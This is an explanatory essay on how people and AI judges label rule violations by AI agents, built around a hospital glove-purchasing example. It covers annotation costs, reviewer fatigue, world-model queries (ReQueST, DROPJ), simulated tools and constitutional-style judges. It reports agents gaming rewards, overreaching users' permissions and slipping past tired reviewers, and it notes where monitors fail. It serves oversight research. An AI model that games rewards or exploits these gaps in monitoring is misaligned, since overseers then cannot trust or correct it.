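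Ten seconds is also optimistic for anything harder than checking a certificate. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four people with software expertise mark the errors in 148 traces, which are complete records of an agent's steps on a task. Each trace took 30 to 40 minutes and cost $12.66, or about $1,900 for the whole set. The annotators found 841 errors, so finding each one cost a little over $2. The cost per error was this low only because the agents made nearly six errors per task. If one task in 1,000 contained a violation, finding one at the same price per trace would cost about $12,700.

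Labelling *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* took six months. Hendrycks and colleagues needed annotators who could read the obscure language the games were written in, which ruled out crowd workers, so student members of the team did the work. They read more than 400,000 lines of source code and made 3,712 annotations. A label on the line of code that handles a theft applies whenever any agent commits that theft, so nobody has to review individual playthroughs. The hospital could do something similar for rules that its purchasing software already enforces, but most real-world settings have no source code to annotate. *MACHIAVELLI*, a 2023 benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, also used text games but relied on a language model to label them.

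### Disagreement and changing rules

Reviewers often disagree about where a long task went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 graduate students in computer science to locate AI agents' mistakes in failed tasks that averaged 156 steps. When two students labelled the same task, they agreed on which part of the system was responsible 66% of the time, and on the exact step 40% of the time. In 38% of cases, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then had to settle the disagreements, and the researchers discarded 60 of 1,200 tasks because the labels remained ambiguous or poorly supported.

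Reviewers do better on short cases with clear guidance. Two annotators for the Jiminy Cricket games labelled the same 42 scenarios, using a list of examples for comparison. They always agreed on the broad moral category and agreed 95% of the time on the finer one, which included severity. Good information can also help with long tasks. In *CodeTracer* (2026), the researchers labelled agents' mistakes themselves, using the correct solution and a working copy of the software. Their agreement on the critical step reached a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The hospital's overseer would also do better with the procurement rules and the supplier's file open, though she would need more than ten seconds.

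Expert labels contain mistakes even when annotators appear to agree. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) re-examined the TRAIL data and found overlapping categories, such as "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance". It also found annotators' explanations that contradicted the text they had marked. A developer can reduce such errors by having three people judge every action, but this increases the review time from 278 hours to 833.

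A change in the rules can make correct labels wrong. Suppose the hospital must invite competing bids for orders above $50,000, and it lowers that limit to $30,000. Any order between those amounts that an overseer allowed with only one bid is now mislabeled. If she recorded her reasons, the hospital can find and correct these labels in minutes; otherwise, someone has to review the orders again. Saunders and colleagues suggest collecting explanations so that a Blocker can learn from fewer examples, but the explanations would also make labels easier to update.

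In his 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that developers can currently pay people to answer questions such as whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. He argues that some tasks will eventually become too hard for any expert developers could hire.

### Spending fewer hours

Developers can save much of an overseer's time by showing her the orders the penalty model is least certain about, instead of thousands of routine orders for printer paper. An order that the model gives a 30% chance of being a violation is more useful to label than one it gives a 0.01% chance, provided that the low rating is right. The Road Runner agent died in a corner that the Blocker considered safe, so a system that consulted a person only about doubtful cases would have missed it. Saunders and colleagues therefore recommend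 calling the overseer back for unfamiliar situations too. It is also useful to have her review a small random sample of all orders, which is the simplest way to estimate how common violations are.

A small number of labels can considerably improve error detection. *MAADBench* (2026) compared 25 methods of detecting errors made by teams of AI agents that solve puzzles. It scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct step, so guessing scores 0.5. Language models with no labelled examples scored between 0.54 and 0.60, and the best method trained only on correct steps scored 0.70. The best methods reached 0.80 with labels for 5% of the errors and 0.88 with full labels, so the first 5% accounted for more than half of the improvement. These errors were ordinary mistakes in puzzles, not violations of norms.

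A filter that takes little compute can also select which actions a person sees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Its first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, though the company had only 52 real examples of dangerous actions to test it on. A more careful AI check then examines the flagged actions. Suppose the hospital had an equally good filter but sent the flagged orders to its overseer instead. She would review about 8,500 of the 100,000 actions, including nine of the ten violations, in under 24 hours instead of 278. She would still see more than 900 lawful orders for each violation.

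Producing more violations to label can also reduce the human time needed. Leike suggests inserting flaws into an agent's work so that nobody has to search for them, although making them look natural is difficult. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, so that they attempt many catastrophes while the overseer is there to block them. They warn that agents that learn faster may produce fewer violations, because they soon stop attempting the actions needed to train the Blocker.

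A trained Blocker spreads the cost of its training labels over every action it later reviews, and developers can reuse it with other agents. But each new agent may behave in ways the Blocker has not seen, so the overseer has to return to labeling from time to time. AI judges could do much of this work for less money. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, report that an AI label costs less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label.

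### Approval fatigue

The calculations so far assume that the overseer notices every violation in the actions she reviews. Programmers who use coding agents can test this assumption, because many agents ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

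In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each answered permission requests while working on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI check blocked 89% of the same commands.

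Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with its own automated check. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their employer's files. Low stakes could explain why they caught so few commands overall, but not why they caught fewer as the session went on, since the stakes didn't change.

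The same problem occurs in real incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and computer files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script may look routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The hospital's overseer would face the same difficulty if her screen showed only an order number and a price.

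An audit that finds no violations is much less reassuring if the overseer misses many of them. If she noticed only 13.6% of violations, 30,000 labels with none flagged would show only that the true rate was below about 7 in 10,000. To support the original claim that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, she would need about 220,000 labels, or more than 600 hours, and would presumably become even less attentive as she went. The hospital could measure how many violations she notices by adding a few fake ones to her queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many she caught.

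Sending more actions to a human reviewer can make the agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this conclusion on a model of a reviewer who tires, not on an experiment with people. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's figures, suppose an agent takes 600 actions a day, and a reviewer catches 17% of violations in her first 50 requests and 5% after that. If she reviews everything, she will catch about 6% of violations. If a filter as good as Anthropic's first stage sends her only the 51 or so most suspicious actions, she will catch about 16%. The filter lets her catch more than twice as many violations with less than a tenth of the work, though neither result is good enough for the hospital.

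Companies have begun to design their products around this limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's argument that systems should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. It also describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, which asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing ones who do not benefit from approval. On that advice, the hospital should not ask its finance director to review an order that would save her own budget $20,000.

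People can also decide some questions in advance, but they often put them off. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants wrote their own rules for an agent. Only 26 of their 140 rules settled a question beforehand, while the other 114 told the agent to ask. Users often approved when asked, and they had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions the agent carried out in this group. A ban on sharing private data would have blocked every overreaching action of that kind without blocking anything the task required. Clear rules like this one and the one on glove certificates do not need a person to apply them each time.

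Review may work better when people judge whole plans. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some users must have rejected plans because they preferred a different approach, not because they were concerned about safety, but the rejections do suggest that people read the plans. If the hospital's overseer reviewed a month's purchasing plan instead of several hundred separate orders, she would have fewer decisions to make and could spot a split purchase.

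## Judging imagined behaviour instead of real behaviour

An overseer who reviews real orders has to wait for violations to turn up. Developers can instead show her hypothetical behaviour, which a computer simulates or describes but nobody carries out. If they ask her to judge a hypothetical order for uncertified gloves, the hospital pays only for her time, and no patient is at risk if she answers "forbidden".

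This also saves a lot of time. At ten seconds per judgment, the overseer might need 3,300 hours to find 120 violations among real actions. If developers design half of the imagined orders to be violations, she will see 120 in 40 minutes. The developers must then correct the penalty model's probabilities, because violations are much rarer in real purchasing.

Developers can also write cases that the hospital's records lack, such as an order for gloves from the cheapest supplier, which has no certificate. They can then change one fact at a time, so that the gloves are for cleaners, or the certificate expired yesterday. Because no real order is waiting, the overseer has time to look up the rule or phone a lawyer.

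### How ReQueST works

Reddy and colleagues developed a method of this kind called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of driving. At the start, the agent has no information about how its surroundings work, what the user wants or which states are unsafe. The user knows what she wants and which states are unsafe, but her time is limited.

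The first step is to train a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action. The researchers let an agent act at random, with nobody judging it, and trained the world model on the recordings. The model gives each trajectory τ a probability

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the states and a₀, a₁ and so on the actions. If the states are images, another network first compresses each image into a short list of numbers.

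Next, the computer composes a trajectory for the user to judge. It starts with a rough one and adjusts it by gradient descent, a series of small changes that raise the value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The first term measures how useful a label on this trajectory would be, and the second measures how realistic the trajectory is according to the world model. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the search may produce clips that nobody can interpret, while a very high λ may produce clips too ordinary to improve the reward model much.

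The user labels each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks, each with a different random starting point, learn to predict her labels. The reward model averages their predictions and scores a step as

r = P(good) × R(good) + P(neutral) × R(neutral) + P(unsafe) × R(unsafe)

In one experiment, the reward was 1 for a good step, −10 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. A step with an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe scored 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. The score is the expected task reward minus the expected penalty for unsafe behaviour, and one model predicts both.

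The computer then creates new trajectories using the updated networks, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The agent acts for real only after that. It predicts the outcomes of various plans with the world model, scores them with the reward model, carries out the first action of the best plan, and then plans again.

### Four kinds of query

In each round, ReQueST composes four trajectories, each with its own version of J.

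| What the search maximises | What a label can reveal | Typical clip in a driving game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the four networks | Where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Predicted penalty (the lowest reward) | Whether the reward model has the right idea of "unsafe" | The car heads straight for the grass |
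| Distance from everything labelled so far | Behaviour that no earlier label covers | The car stays still |

To measure disagreement, the researchers calculate how far each network's probabilities lie from the average of all four:

J = average of KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

where pᵢ is the prediction of network i, p̄ is the average prediction, and KL is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. For the hospital, a query of this kind might be an order whose certificate expires on the day of delivery.

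ReQueST uses queries with a high predicted reward to look for errors in the reward model before the agent is deployed. Saunders and colleagues encountered a similar error in Road Runner, where the agent found a corner that the Blocker wrongly treated as safe. ReQueST might generate an order for gloves at a huge discount from a certified supplier owned by the purchasing officer's brother. If the reward model scores that order highly, the overseer can correct the score before anyone places such an order.

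Low-reward queries supply examples of violations, which are rare in ordinary data. Novelty queries are most useful early in training, when the four networks may agree only because none has been trained on relevant data.

### Tests with simulated users

In the simplest test, an agent had to cross a square map to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started in the corner near the goal, far from the trap. In the final test it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way.

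*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) compares ReQueST with two methods that collected labels only on real behaviour in the training environment. The agent pursued the highest predicted reward in one, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues, and moved at random in the other. Neither method produced a reward model that recognised the trap, and the resulting agents got caught in it about 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, although the agent had never visited one, and the ReQueST agent never entered the trap. A chart in the paper shows that agent's success rate at roughly 60–80%, so in some runs it stayed safe without reaching the goal.

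The queries also corrected an error in the reward model. The first examples showed the agent moving up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model gave high scores to positions further in that direction. The high-reward queries therefore showed positions in the far corner, which the user labelled neutral.

However, this test made danger easy to imagine, because the researchers wrote the world model by hand, set λ to zero and let each query place the agent anywhere on the map. The result shows that labels on well-chosen imaginary states can teach a reward model about a danger the agent has never encountered, but not that a learned world model can depict that danger.

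Car Racing, a video game seen from above, required a world model learned from images. The agent earned points for reaching new stretches of road and lost them for driving on grass. ReQueST's agent scored nearly 1,700, while the agents trained on real behaviour stayed below 1,000. Leaving out the low-reward queries hurt performance most, because the car seldom left the road unless the search made it. The most realistic clips, which followed the world model's predictions exactly, gave the best results.

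On the map, ReQueST did better than the other methods only when the agent started the test in a different corner from the one it had trained in. Otherwise it did about as well or worse. It also had no advantage in recognising handwritten digits when the test used the digits from training. In Car Racing, ReQueST did better even though training and test conditions were the same, because real driving gave the other methods few unsafe or varied examples. Imagined cases are therefore most useful for situations that ordinary experience leaves out, which include most norm violations.

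In these experiments, a program with the correct reward function simulated the users and answered every query, so the results don't show whether people could understand the clips and label them consistently.

### Real people in a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues repeated the method with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022). Their agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples by walking up to them. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

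This time the world model learned from human exploration instead of random actions. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours walking around the arena, recording about 15,000 trajectories of up to 15 seconds. Their instructions were to explore as widely as possible, look at everything from many angles, eat apples only sometimes, and never fall off. Given a starting image and a list of actions, the world model could predict hundreds of frames, including the gate opening when the agent stepped on the button.

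Contractors labelled the imagined clips using reward sketching. A contractor moves through a short video and draws a curve beneath it with the mouse, and the curve's height at each moment is the score. The guidelines set the height at 0 if no apple was in view, 2.5 if one was far away, 5 if it was close and 10 if the agent was almost touching it. As soon as the agent came too close to the edge, the contractor had to draw −10, even if an apple was within reach. The guidelines did not allow heights between 0 and −10, so the sketches graded how well the agent was doing at the task but not how much danger it was in.

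The first 500 clips came from random actions and took 8 hours to sketch. The researchers trained a reward model on them, then searched for 200 more clips with very high or very low predicted reward, which took another 2 hours to sketch. Judging took only 10 of the 170 hours of human work, and the rest went into the world model. If the hospital had such a world model and a rule changed, it could keep the world model and repeat only the judging.

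The trained agent ate two of the three apples on average. A conventional agent, which learned by trial and error from the true rewards, ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of which came from contractors' mistakes while exploring.

The agent performed much better with the richer labels. When contractors marked moments only as good, unsafe or neutral, it barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. A sketch also gives the agent credit for getting closer to an apple.

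In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the reward the conventional agent received, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and ate hardly any apples. ReQueST's agent could still do the task, because its rewards came from the reward model and moving the blocks gained it nothing.

Some scores came from a rule instead of from people. An agent that followed only the sketches would walk up to an apple and stand there, so the researchers added a large bonus for when the predicted score rose and then suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent eats an apple. The agent sometimes collected the bonus without eating the apple, by approaching it and turning sharply away.

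The world model also had visible faults, with apples shimmering in and out of view and long sequences that could break down into a jumble of colours. In principle, developers could use a world model to check a finished agent before releasing it, but this one was not accurate enough. The researchers chose some of the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which developers could not safely do where a failure causes harm.

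### Asking for reasons as well as preferences

ReQueST composes queries by gradient descent, which is slow. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, found that it took more than three minutes to produce each 50-step clip of Car Racing. A user would have had to wait about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best result.

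Their method, DROPJ, has the user create the clips by playing the game inside the world model. She drives for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each and deliberately leaves the road in some of them. These five minutes of play produced more varied clips than the search did. With the same kind of label, agents trained on the played clips also scored higher, although the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.06).

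DROPJ's other change is to ask for justifications, the reasons behind a preference. The user watches two clips and says whether each one is safe. She states a preference only if both are. Her answers determine a number μ, which is the target for the predicted probability that the first clip is better:

| User's answers | μ |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe, and the first is better | 0.75 |
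| Both are safe and equally good, or both are unsafe | 0.5 |
| Both are safe, and the second is better | 0.25 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 |

The reward model then learns by minimising

−μ log P − (1 − μ) log(1 − P)

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first clip is better. If μ is 0.75, the best fit gives the first clip a total score ln 3, or about 1.1, above the second. If μ is 1, a wider gap always fits better, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. A clip that is unsafe therefore loses far more than one that is merely slow.

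With 500 comparisons, the car trained on justifications slowed down for bends and almost never touched the grass. It left the road significantly less than cars trained on preferences alone, but earned fewer points than the best of them. The extra questions added little work, since each comparison took 7.9 seconds on average instead of 7.4. A conventional agent trained on the true rewards earned the most points, but spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning.

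Justifications can also rank one kind of violation above another. In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the user named the most serious problem in each pair of clips, and each problem had its own weight in place of the 1 in the table. Lowering the weight for potholes from 1 to 0.95 made the car almost never leave the road but hit more potholes. Lowering the weight for grass instead had the opposite effect. But the weights did not always act separately. When Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered the weight for collisions, the car also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

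DROPJ discards some of the user's feedback. The user says whether each clip is safe, but two unsafe clips get the same label as two equally good ones. The reward model therefore cannot learn from the unsafe pair that both clips are forbidden, or that one is much worse than the other. Training a separate penalty model on the user's answers about safety would make sense for norms.

The answers about pairs with an unsafe clip also need to be accurate. When the researchers changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car drove almost as safely. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the method worked with up to 10% errors but failed above 15%. A second person labelled the same 600 pairs. Among the pairs with an unsafe clip that both people answered, they disagreed on only 2%. But one or both had skipped 210 of the 600, because the world model had produced something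 unclear or because the case was debatable. With norms, developers often most need to settle the debatable cases.

### Language models as the world

The hospital's agent works with emails, supplier websites and purchasing software, so its environment is mostly text, which another language model can simulate. When the agent issues a command to order gloves, for example, the developers' software sends it to the second model instead of the supplier, and that model writes a plausible confirmation. The agent reads the reply and continues. An overseer can then read and label the transcript of a purchase that never happened.

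*PhGPO* (2026) describes such a simulator in detail. The model simulating the tools receives the tool's name, the agent's command, the user's request and a record of recent steps. It is instructed to return only what the tool would return, such as a status message or a few lines of data.

Ruan and colleagues pioneered this approach for safety testing with ToolEmu in 2023. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools in 144 test cases, and an evaluation took about 15 minutes instead of the 8 hours needed in a real test environment. In these cases, according to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important, and an adversarial version of the simulator sets up circumstances in which a careless assumption does damage. For the hospital, the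 request might be "reorder gloves at the best price", with an uncertified supplier at the top of the search results. The adversarial simulator serves a similar purpose to ReQueST's low-reward queries, but it is guided by a written test case instead of a reward model.

When people checked the failures that ToolEmu had found, they judged 68.8% of them to be real risks. The rest, nearly a third, were false alarms, and a penalty model would learn little about real purchasing from an overseer's labels on them.

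By 2026, simulated tools were widely used for training as well as testing. *CM2* (2026) calls simulation by language models the dominant approach to training agents that use tools, because real software connections take so much work to maintain. It cites one small model built to imitate more than 20,000 tools. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates whole scenarios automatically. Each scenario lists the tools it needs, including safe ones and ones that would cross a boundary, and the program records the simulated state so that later replies can reflect earlier actions.

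Overseers can label either a finished transcript or the next action in an unfinished one. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines the second task as

y = f(a, H, u, T)

where a is the proposed action, H the history so far, u the user's request, T the descriptions of the tools, and y the label. *StepGuard* (2026) also records whether a source of risk is present, which is a separate matter from whether the agent acted safely. A transcript may contain a forged certificate and still be safe, if the agent notices the forgery and declines to order.

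People usually agree on whether a transcript is unsafe, but they agree less often on why. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people sorted 216 transcripts into safe, unsafe and failed runs, and gave the same answer for 210. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students each examined 50 unsafe transcripts. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 85% of the time on the source of the risk and on the harm it could cause, but only 67% of the time on how the agent had gone wrong. Justifications would probably be less consistent for purchasing than for driving on grass.

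Long simulations are less reliable than short ones. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as world models that predict whether an agent's action will lead to a violation. Because most actions were safe, the models could reach fairly high accuracy and still miss many of the risky cases. Their predictions of risk also became less reliable further into the future. An imagined year of dealings with a glove supplier may be too unrealistic to judge, even if a single imagined order is realistic enough.

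The same study used the predictions to block actions as agents worked. In office-style digital tasks, blocking improved rule-following for all four agents tested, but three of them completed less of their work, and token use rose to 6.3 times its usual level. Some safety gains remained even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit did not depend on their accuracy. Training a penalty model on imagined transcripts in advance avoids most of the extra computation during use, because the hospital does not have to simulate the future before every order.

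### Can a world model show dangers it has never seen?

A world model learns from data and may depict unsafe events wrongly if the data contain none, but collecting examples of such events means letting them happen. This problem applies to ReQueST itself, because its random exploration may enter unsafe states before any user has labelled anything.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that had to avoid two areas, but the training data never showed it entering one of them. When a planned route led into that area, the world model showed the car jumping to a safe place. An overseer who watched this clip would correctly label it safe, even though the real route would take the car into the area it had to avoid.

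Reddy and colleagues reply that developers need to face this problem only once, because they can reuse a world model for many later tasks. They also suggest training it on past failures or on safe demonstrations by experts. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest replacing real accidents with less harmful events, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. Their own data came from 600 drives, some of which deliberately included unsafe actions, so their claim that training involved no unsafe states covers only what happened after those recordings.

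The best evidence against the objection comes from the 3D arena. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording in which a contractor had done something unsafe, trained a new world model, and collected new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. It did not need examples of falls, because contractors had already given −10 for coming close to the edge.

This works only if danger can be seen coming. It would fail for a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, because the cup is safe until the robot lets go. The contractors also had to be able to explore safely, which most people can do in an arena with apples but few can do flying a helicopter.

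Another solution is to treat uncertain predictions as unsafe. Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much the predictions differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, their system counts the predicted state as a failure, even if it looks safe. They set the threshold using familiar data, so that it rejects no more than a chosen share of ordinary predictions. The method prevented failures in simulation and with a real robot arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a similar adjustment made while the robot is moving. The system compares each predicted state with the sensor readings that follow, and becomes more cautious as the error grows. The drawback is that the hospital's agent would avoid every unfamiliar supplier.

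For many norms, though, the objection is weaker than it is for robots. An order for uncertified gloves is a violation because of facts that developers can write into the case, and the overseer can judge it without knowing what happens next. Language models are also trained on accounts of fraud, forged documents and procurement scandals, so they can simulate these offences without anyone at the hospital committing them. Violations of norms that depend on consequences are harder to judge. If an order is wrong only because it would leave a ward without gloves in March, the overseer's label is no more reliable than the simulator's prediction of how many gloves the ward will use.

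## AI judges that apply written rules

Language models can simulate far more purchases than an overseer has time to read. If an AI judge labels the purchases, people can instead write the rules and check how well the judge applies them.

The argument for dividing the work this way is that an hour spent writing rules settles more orders than an hour spent labeling. When an overseer labels an order, she settles only that one, but a sentence she adds to the rules, such as "cleaners may use uncertified gloves, but surgeons may not", applies to every order the judge reads. If the hospital lowers its bidding limit, she can change one number and have the judge relabel the stored orders. The judge can also read all ten parts of a split purchase together, and it does not tire. A supplier who disputes a label can look up the sentence behind it, which is impossible with a reward model trained on thousands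 of comparisons.

Checking the judge takes a fixed amount of work, however many orders it later labels. Suppose the hospital's lawyers prepare 300 orders that break the certificate rule, and the judge flags all of them. The hospital can then be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than 1% of violations like these. At ten minutes per order, preparing them takes 50 hours. Doing the same for several hundred rules would take more than 10,000 hours, so the hospital would probably test only the most important rules this thoroughly.

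### From a written rule to a training update

Suppose the rule is: "Gloves for clinical use must come from a supplier whose safety certificate covers that use on the delivery date. If you cannot confirm this, do not order." During training, the agent proposes to buy a year's supply of surgical gloves from the $80,000 supplier. The developers' software sends the judge the rule, the order and the supplier's file, with instructions to give an explanation followed by one word, "allowed" or "forbidden".

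The judge might write that the rule applies because surgeons will wear the gloves, and that the file contains no certificate. It then gives the word "forbidden" a probability of 0.97. The penalty is $40,000, as before, so the expected penalty in thousands of dollars is 0.97 × 40 = 38.8. The order saves 20, so it scores 20 − 38.8 = −18.8.

From the same starting point, the agent also proposes to buy from the certified supplier. That saves nothing, and the judge gives it a 0.01 chance of being a violation, so it scores −0.4. The average of the two scores is −9.6. A common type of training algorithm then changes the agent's parameters θ by

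Δθ = α (S − S̄) ∇ log π(a | s)

for each proposal. Here S is the proposal's score, S̄ is the average score, and α sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction in which the parameters must move to make action a more likely in state s. The uncertified order scored 9.2 below the average, so the update makes it less likely. The certified order scored 9.2 above it and becomes more likely.

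Developers can also keep the 0.97 as a label and train a penalty model on many such labels. A small penalty model costs less to run on every order than a judge that writes out its reasoning.

### How the method developed

Researchers at Anthropic introduced this kind of training in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They wrote 16 principles about harm. A chatbot answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers using a randomly chosen principle, rewrote them, and trained on the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using a principle, and its choices were used to train the reward model. The principles replaced tens of thousands of human labels about harm, but people still labelled answers for helpfulness.

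When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6. That limit is acceptable for comparisons, where it matters most which answer wins, but it would be useless for calculating an expected penalty, which requires the actual probability of a violation. The hospital would have to check the judge's probabilities against orders with known answers before multiplying its 0.97 by $40,000.

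In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels. In a summarisation task, people preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from the model it started from 71% of the time. The figure was 73% for the model trained on human labels, and people had no overall preference between the two trained models. In a separate harmlessness test, raters judged 88% of the answers from the model trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels.

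Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs about 6 cents, compared with 67 cents for a human label. The AI price included judging every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because the judge tended to favour an answer based on its position. At 6 cents each, the 1.2 million labels needed to find 120 rare violations would cost the hospital $72,000, not far below the $103,000 it would pay in wages at $31 an hour. The labels would cost under $3,600 at the price Gilardi and colleagues reported for short texts, which was less than $0.003 each. The actual cost depends mostly on how much of each supplier's file the judge has to read.

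*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, split each rule into simple propositions, such as whether an answer contains an apology or criticises the user. A model estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true, and the reward becomes

R = R(helpful) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where the weights w come from a small set of examples. The trained model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, and a model trained on human feedback scored 91.7. For the hospital, the propositions might be "surgeons will use these gloves" and "the certificate is valid on the delivery date". An overseer can check each of these separately, and so find out which part of the rule the judge gets wrong.

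In all these methods, the judge is given the rules, but the model being trained receives only scores based on them. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, taught the rules to the model itself. The researchers gave a model a written safety policy and had it reason about the policy before answering. A judge that was also given the policy selected the best examples. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on those examples, so that it learned to recall the relevant rules. Next, they used reinforcement learning, with scores from a judge that was given the policy but not the model's reasoning. An agent trained this way might apply the certificate rule to a product that never came up in training.

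### Which rules developers use now

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe the usual practice as using a mixture of human and AI feedback to evaluate a model's outputs against specifications that developers have typically written themselves. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, forbids models from taking illegal actions, and a September 2025 revision added rules for agents, such as staying within the scope of action the user has agreed to. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, rewritten in January 2026, relies mainly on explained values and good judgment, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers.

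People still label some of the data. For example, Anthropic pays crowd workers to choose between answers. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes rewards from a reward model trained on human preferences and from a "critic" model that grades answers against a written rubric.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on September 14, 2026. The company calls the code the "primary governing document" for training these models (quoted in Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*). It opened a six-week public consultation and planned to use a revised version from 2027. The draft would require models never to resist correction or shutdown and to treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). A model would therefore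 have to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the only gloves within budget had no certificate, an agent that followed the code would report that it could not complete the order.

The draft in effect prohibits violations outright, because no saving can turn a violation into a success. Whether a model learns this depends on how training scores violations and honest reports of failure. Suppose a completed task scores 1, while a detected violation and an honest report of failure both score 0. If the judge misses 17% of violations and the task can't be completed within the rules, breaking them scores 0.17 on average and reporting failure scores 0, so training would reward the violation. To prevent this, developers would have to score each detected violation below about −0.2.

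Models also judge agents' actions while the agents are in use. In Claude Code's auto mode, the judge reads the user's messages, the agent's commands, and written rules about what to block. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve something dangerous. At the hospital, a judge like this would see the order for gloves but not the agent's assurance that the certificate was on its way.

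### How often AI judges are wrong

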